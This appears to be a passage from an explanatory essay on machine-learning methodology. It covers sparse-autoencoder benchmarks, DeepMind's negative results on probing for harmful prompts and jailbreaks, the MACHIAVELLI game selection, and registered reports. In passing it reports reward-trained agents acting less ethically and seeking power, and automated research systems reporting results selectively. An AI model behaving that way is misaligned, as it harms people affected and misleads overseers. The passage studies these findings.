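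### Detection and steering in AxBench

Kantamneni and colleagues tested only detection. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features and had a language model write 144 training examples per concept.

For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. Five answers were used to choose the steering strength and the other five to score it. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and any rating of zero makes the overall score zero.

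| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen on training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs on both tasks, though prompting the model to include the concept was by far the best way to steer. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, so they had a stake in its results, but they had no such stake in prompting or the difference in means.

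The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers chose the feature. Choosing it with labelled examples rather than by its published label closed about 90% of the detection gap between SAEs and the best method. So the published labels caused much of the poor result, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. However, anyone with labelled examples could also train a probe, and even the better-chosen feature was only about as good as a classifier that counts words. Choosing features with labelled examples didn't improve steering.

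The steering scores also depend on the language model that rated the answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that the model's ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.58, about the same as the human raters' correlation with each other (0.57). Only five people took part in that check, rating 30 answers each, and a correlation of 0.57 means that they often disagreed.

### DeepMind publishes its negative results

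In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted its own negative results online. The team had released the SAEs used in the main tests above, so it had reason to hope the SAEs would succeed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (additions meant to get around a model's safety training). They trained the probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous question.

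Linear probes were nearly perfect, even with the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data but generalised less well than the linear probe. The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too few chat conversations, so they retrained them in several ways, but this closed only about half the gap. The negative result is more convincing because the researchers had put extra effort into improving the SAEs.

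The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and moved its effort to other research. It hadn't considered the material suitable for a paper, so the results might have stayed unpublished without the informal post. A moderator featured the post on one forum, partly because it reported negative results.

Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test what it seemed to, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better probes. A classifier restricted to a few concepts need not generalise better than one that uses the full activations. A reader added that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when good labelled data exist. These objections limit what the experiment can show about the accuracy of SAE features, but someone who needs a working monitor still has reason to prefer the linear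 probe, which performed better and used fewer resources.

In the discussion, the team answered that the probing result was only one of its reasons. It had also considered known defects of SAEs and several negative results from other projects, including AxBench and work by Kantamneni and colleagues. This evidence was not fully independent, because two members of the team had worked with Kantamneni. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team leader Nanda described a wider move towards work that researchers can check on concrete tasks. The accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only when those fail.

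### Choosing features that affect the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov challenged the AxBench steering result in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), two months after DeepMind's post. They argued that the texts that activate a feature don't show what strengthening it does. One feature in Gemma responds to the word "primary". Strengthening it a little had no effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school". Strengthening another feature made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

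Arad and colleagues calculated an output score to find features of the second kind. They listed the 20 tokens that a feature's direction points to most strongly. They then strengthened the feature while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely the top-ranked of those tokens became. The score requires only one run of the model per feature and no labelled data. They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B after removing features with low output scores.

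| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, AxBench result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that dropping features improved the score two- to threefold, but part of that improvement came from rerunning the test. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise appeared before they dropped any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable rating model may explain why the rerun scored higher. Dropping features multiplied the rerun's score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

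The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Filtering by output score removes a feature and its concept from the average rather than finding a better feature for that concept, while the LoRA and prompting scores cover all 500 concepts. If the remaining concepts are easy to steer towards by any method, LoRA would do better on them too. A fair test would score every method on the same remaining concepts. Still, some features clearly steer well despite AxBench's low average, so that average was a poor reason to give up on steering with SAEs.

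### SAE research in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to replace bad labels with better ones. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the SAE features active in posts with that tag. For each forum they kept the 50 best matches and tested whether the features steered Gemma-2-9B towards the tagged topic. On several forums the scores were close to AxBench's score for LoRA but still below prompting. Adding the output score of Arad and colleagues helped modestly. To guard against overfitting their procedure, they tuned it without four of the forums and one of the two layers.

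This comparison has the same weakness as the previous one, because the LoRA score comes from different and probably harder concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen think this may be because the labels were simpler. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, believing that AxBench had used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer.

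Newer results on detection are less encouraging. The SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier ones on another benchmark but were only marginally better on Kantamneni's 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Linear probes detected these features with an F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE; F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, and argues for improving how features are calculated instead of abandoning the approach.

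Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned the usual measures of sparse autoencoder (SAE) quality. They built SAEs with one part fixed at random values or kept close to them. These did almost as well as normal SAEs on how interpretable their features seemed (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and about as well on making targeted changes to a model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

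The results show that a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real concepts, but they don't show that the features of normal SAEs are random. In one version, each direction could move until its cosine similarity to its random starting direction fell to 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Such a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this version could still learn a lot in training.

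Researchers now disagree about what SAEs are for. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results concern concepts people already know, and that SAEs remain useful for discovering unknown ones. DeepMind's team had made one such discovery when SAE features revealed formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries but then found that logistic regression could lead to them too, so claims about discovery also need strong baselines. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's ordinary neurons describe its activity as sparsely as SAE features do. Neurons would therefore provide another baseline, with no extra training needed.

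### Thirty of the 134 MACHIAVELLI games

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether AI agents behave ethically while pursuing a goal. It consists of 134 text-based games in which an agent chooses what a character does. The agent earns points for achieving goals, and the benchmark separately measures harms such as unethical acts and power-seeking. The paper that introduced the benchmark reported a tension between earning points and behaving well. In its experiments, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise points behaved less ethically than one that chose at random.

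A critic trying to reproduce the work pointed out that these averages covered only 30 of the games. The paper explains in one sentence that the creators chose games "where points and harms are positively correlated". In such games, an agent that collects more points will tend to do more harm, so the selection largely guarantees the headline result. As with choosing favourable datasets from the UCR archive, the general claim can be wrong even if every reported number is correct.

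To see how large the effect could be, suppose that the difference in harm between trained and random agents is normally distributed across the 134 games, with a mean of zero. The 30 games in which trained agents do the most harm relative to random ones would then average about 1.3 standard deviations above zero. The creators may not have chosen exactly those 30, and the paper doesn't fully explain how they did choose. The critic found only a fixed list in the code.

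The creators disclosed the selection, and there is a reasonable case for it. Researchers who want to make agents less harmful without lowering their scores need games in which the two goals conflict, and they would learn little from the others. But the results then support a narrower claim, that agents trained for points do more harm in games that reward harm. Results for all 134 games would show how common the conflict is. Without them, a developer might wrongly conclude that training an agent for reward usually makes it less ethical than one that acts at random.

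The critic also objected to comparing the trained agents with language models. The reinforcement learning agent practised each game about 500 times, or perhaps 8,000 if the critic read the code correctly. The language model played without any practice and saw only the current scene, with no memory of earlier events. A difference in points or harm could come from practice or memory, so it is weak evidence about which kind of agent is more ethical.

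## Accepting papers before the results are known

DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results in an informal post because it didn't consider them suitable for a paper. Some journals, especially in psychology, now decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its results.

### Registered reports, preregistration and results-blind review

A study that goes through this process is a registered report. It takes four steps:

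1. The authors submit a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the analysis.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan before the authors collect any data. If the revised plan satisfies them, the journal accepts it in principle, which commits the journal to publishing the study.
3. The authors carry out the plan.
4. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the evidence supports their interpretation. The journal then publishes the paper, whether or not the hypothesis held up.

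Acceptance in principle can be hard to get. In an early count, Innovations for Poverty Action reported that the *Journal of Development Economics* had received 46 plans and rejected 25 of the first 30 it decided on.

Preregistration often means only that researchers deposit a time-stamped plan in a registry such as OSF or AsPredicted. Nobody reviews the plan, and no journal promises to publish the study. Wiseman et al. (2019) treat this as a separate practice from registered reports. Readers can compare the paper with the plan to see what changed. But researchers can still abandon the study, and according to Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, they can keep the plan private until they are ready to release it.

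In results-blind review, the experiments are finished but the reviewers don't see the results. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, suggest a two-round version in which reviewers judge the idea and the experimental setup before seeing the results. This reduces reviewers' preference for positive results, but authors can still favor them when deciding what to submit, because they already know the results.

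Papers name these review formats inconsistently. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) proposed "results-blind" review for machine learning, but researchers would run the experiments only after acceptance, which makes the proposal a registered report. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) uses "preregistration" and "registered report" as synonyms.

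### Positive results in psychology

The best evidence that registered reports change what gets published comes from psychology. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. With only 71 reports, the 44% figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way, which is small compared with the 52-point gap.

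If publication bias explained the whole gap, and 44% of all the studies behind the standard papers had also come out positive, there would be 0.44/0.56 = 0.79 positive results for every negative one. In the standard papers the ratio is 0.96/0.04 = 24, so a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one.

That is probably too high, because the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Authors who expect a negative result have more reason to choose a format that guarantees publication. Supporters also promoted the format for replications, which *Registered Reports* says researchers otherwise have little incentive to do. People often repeat a study because they doubt it. If 70% of the studies behind the standard papers had come out positive, the factor would fall from 30 to about 10. Some researchers may also have tried several analyses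 until one was significant. This raises the share of positive results even when every study is published, and a registered plan prevents it too.

But safer hypotheses probably don't explain everything. Even if every hypothesis in the standard papers were true, studies with a 90% chance of detecting a true effect would give positive results only 90% of the time. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are plausibly part of the explanation. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) review early evidence that registered reports work as intended, but warn that the format doesn't solve every problem of irreproducible research.

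### Trials in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried the full process only on a small scale. After a 2019 trial in computer vision, they ran preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. The organisers argued in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* that rewarding only positive results lets many groups repeat the same failures without knowing it.

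*NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2021) collects 23 papers from the first workshop. In six abstracts, the researchers report that their idea failed or that the results were inconclusive. One team expected three features of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, to make a simulated version harder to fool, but found no significant improvement. Another combined neural networks with quantum circuits to play two Atari games and got no meaningful results. In about seven abstracts, the researchers report success, and the other ten abstracts are mixed or unclear, or still read like proposals.

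The 23 workshop papers reported six failures, while none of the 43 classifier papers reported that the new method lost. But the workshop's contributors had volunteered for an unusual way of publishing and may have picked riskier ideas for it, as psychologists may do.

According to the second workshop's site, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors submitted proposals of up to five pages in September 2021, heard the decision in October and had until the following May to submit their results. The organisers accepted ten proposals, but the workshop's proceedings, as listed by the computer science bibliography dblp, contain only three papers with results. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest after a disappointing result. Accepting a proposal in advance doesn't guarantee that the study will be finished, but because the proposals are public, readers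 can see which results are missing.

Karl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that preregistration had not caught on in machine learning. The numbers are very small for a field in which NeurIPS alone received 21,575 main-track papers in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Software engineering has kept the format going for longer. MSR's *Call for Registered Reports* for 2027 and ICSME's *Call for Registrations* for 2026 both continue existing tracks, each run jointly with a journal.

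Some machine-learning researchers register plans on their own. For *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers wrote a dated plan before every paid experiment, including what they would conclude if the experiment failed. Two outcomes they had planned for but "would have preferred not to fire" came true. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports a negative result, and its researchers posted their plans in a public repository before the pilot runs. They also wrote an automatic check to enforce this, but never connected it to the project and found no evidence that it ever ran.

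### Places to publish a failure

Most other efforts in machine learning help authors publish negative results they already have. Karl and colleagues list two active workshops, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" and the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP. An online journal for negative results has had little recent activity, and a 2011 special issue on unexpected results had no successor.

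Reviewers for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) judge whether a paper's evidence supports its claims and whether some readers would be interested. A method doesn't have to beat its rivals, so a paper reporting a tie can be accepted if it claims only a tie. Of the 88 journal papers that NeurIPS (2026) selected for presentation at its conference, 64 came from TMLR, though this figure doesn't show how many reported negative results.

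NeurIPS (2026) asked everyone submitting to the main track of its 2026 conference to choose one of five contribution types, including "Negative Results". The reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) require a negative result to be surprising, to matter to the field and to rest on deeper analysis than an experiment that didn't work. One of the example papers showed in 2016 that the usual explanations could not account for how well neural networks handle new data. A new method that merely ties with its baseline would rarely qualify. Reviewers also know the results when they decide, so this route favours surprising failures over ordinary ones, and most comparisons that a new method loses would still be missing from the literature.

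The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published results, also became an official track of the conference for the first time, as NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced. The challenge addresses a different problem, since it tests claims that have already been published.

### A plan for comparing two methods

Hofman and colleagues designed a short form for registering predictive studies in two phases. Before training, researchers write down the question, the data, the metric and the baselines. After training but before using the test set, they record the final model, its settings and any changes to the plan.

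One of their examples shows why the metric belongs in the first phase. A model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts get that many. Predicting the number of reposts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and drop the second.

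Suppose a team has invented a classifier, N, and wants to know whether it beats an established one, B. Its plan might look like this:

| Item | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
| Datasets | 20, which the journal draws at random from all eligible datasets in a public archive after accepting the plan |
| Search ranges | A listed range for every hyperparameter of both methods |
| Tuning budget | 30 random settings per method on each dataset, compared on validation data |
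| Seeds | Five listed seeds for retraining the best setting; the score is the average test accuracy |
| Crashes | A crashed run gets the accuracy of always guessing the commonest class |
| Decision rule | N is better if it wins on at least 15 of the 20 datasets; otherwise the paper reports no demonstrated improvement |

If the methods are equally good and the datasets are independent, N will pass by luck about 2% of the time. If N really wins on three quarters of such datasets, it will pass 62% of the time. A reviewer could object that this leaves a 38% chance of missing a real improvement, and ask for 40 datasets with a threshold of 27 wins. The risk of a false pass would stay at about 2%, and N's chance of passing would rise to 90%. The number of training runs would double from 1,400 to 2,800, but the team would know this before starting.

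The plan stops the team from picking favourable datasets, as happened in the invented FQT paper, or from choosing among 288 rankings after seeing them. It gives both methods the same number of trials, and acceptance in principle means that a loss would also be published if the team finishes the study. The competition AlgoPerf also fixes its tuning rules in advance, but its organisers write them, whereas the team writing this plan favours one of the methods.

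Accepting papers before the results are known would not correct a badly chosen search range. Suppose a registered comparison of LoRA and PiSSA had tried learning rates only from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.3 × 10⁻⁶. In the experiments on Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA led by about 16 points at those rates. The team could have followed its plan, with equal ranges and budgets for both methods, and still reported that lead as a real advantage.

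A reviewer who knows LoRA might notice. A more reliable safeguard is to require the team to extend the range about threefold whenever the best value lies at its end, then try again until the score falls. PiSSA would then have reached its best rate after one extension and LoRA after three, leaving their scores almost level. The rule wouldn't reveal a bad value for a setting that the plan holds fixed.

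A plan also wouldn't reveal a bug like the one in DeepSpeed, or show that test series had been copied from the training data. Reviewers can object to a weak baseline, which might have helped with the fluid solvers, but only if they know the alternatives. A neutral team would have less reason to choose a weak baseline.

A psychologist who registers a plan usually has to recruit new participants to carry it out, but a machine-learning team can secretly run the whole comparison on public benchmarks first and register it only if the new method wins. Drawing the datasets after acceptance makes this harder, and new or hidden test data would make it harder still.

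### Speed, exploration and dull failures

Karl and colleagues think preregistration failed to catch on partly because machine learning moves fast and researchers need flexibility. At the 2021 workshop, authors waited about a month for a decision, long enough for a rival to publish something similar. But they could learn of a flaw before running the experiment. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, expect this feedback to be especially valuable as computing costs rise. A month's wait seems reasonable before an experiment with 2,800 training runs, but less so before one that takes a single night.

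Registered reports also need reviewers twice. Gencoglu and colleagues concede that good reviewers are too scarce for every paper to go through such a process. It would make more sense to reserve it for large comparisons that many people will rely on.

A more basic objection is that much of machine learning is trial and error, which nobody can plan in detail. Bell and Kampman accept that researchers may not be able to predict a good search range. They suggest registering the tuning procedure instead, or running preliminary experiments and labelling them as exploratory. The inventors of N could then develop it freely and register only the final comparison.

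A plan can also lock in a poor choice. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their form in 90-minute sessions to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept the mean because of the plan. The form allows changes if researchers declare them before testing, and doing that seems better here. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six students described going back to the test data. They had just used a form meant to prevent this, so a form may not achieve much without training or enforcement.

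Many people also fear that too many uninteresting failures would be published. A new method can fail because its inventors tuned it badly or made a mistake in the code, and then the failure is little evidence against the idea. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results can also come from lucky settings or handpicked datasets, and that reviewers should demand careful experiments either way. That is fair, but researchers whose method fails have little reason to keep tuning it once they can publish the failure. A registered tuning budget helps because the paper can limit its claim to N not beating B with 30 settings each.

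Sungmin Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that language models make such records more useful. When people had to search the literature themselves, finding an earlier failure could take more work than repeating it. Researchers can now use a language model to search thousands of reports for earlier failures before starting months of work. Lee also suggests that models trained mostly on successes may overestimate how often experiments work, and proposes testing this by having them predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. Nobody had run the test when the paper appeared, and Lee presents the overall case as an argument rather than a demonstrated fact.

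The point about searching is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how training affects a model's judgement. Lee agrees that publishing negative results without curation could be worse than not publishing them, and wants to separate flawed experiments from sound ones that found no effect. Making that distinction for a benchmark comparison requires the search ranges, the tuning budget and the scores of both methods. Without them, a model could steer researchers away from a good idea that someone tested with the wrong learning rate.

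Researchers would still need a reason to write up their failures, a problem Lee does not solve. Automated research systems could report failures with little extra work, since their logs already contain the failed runs. But the two systems that Luo and colleagues examined also reported their results selectively.
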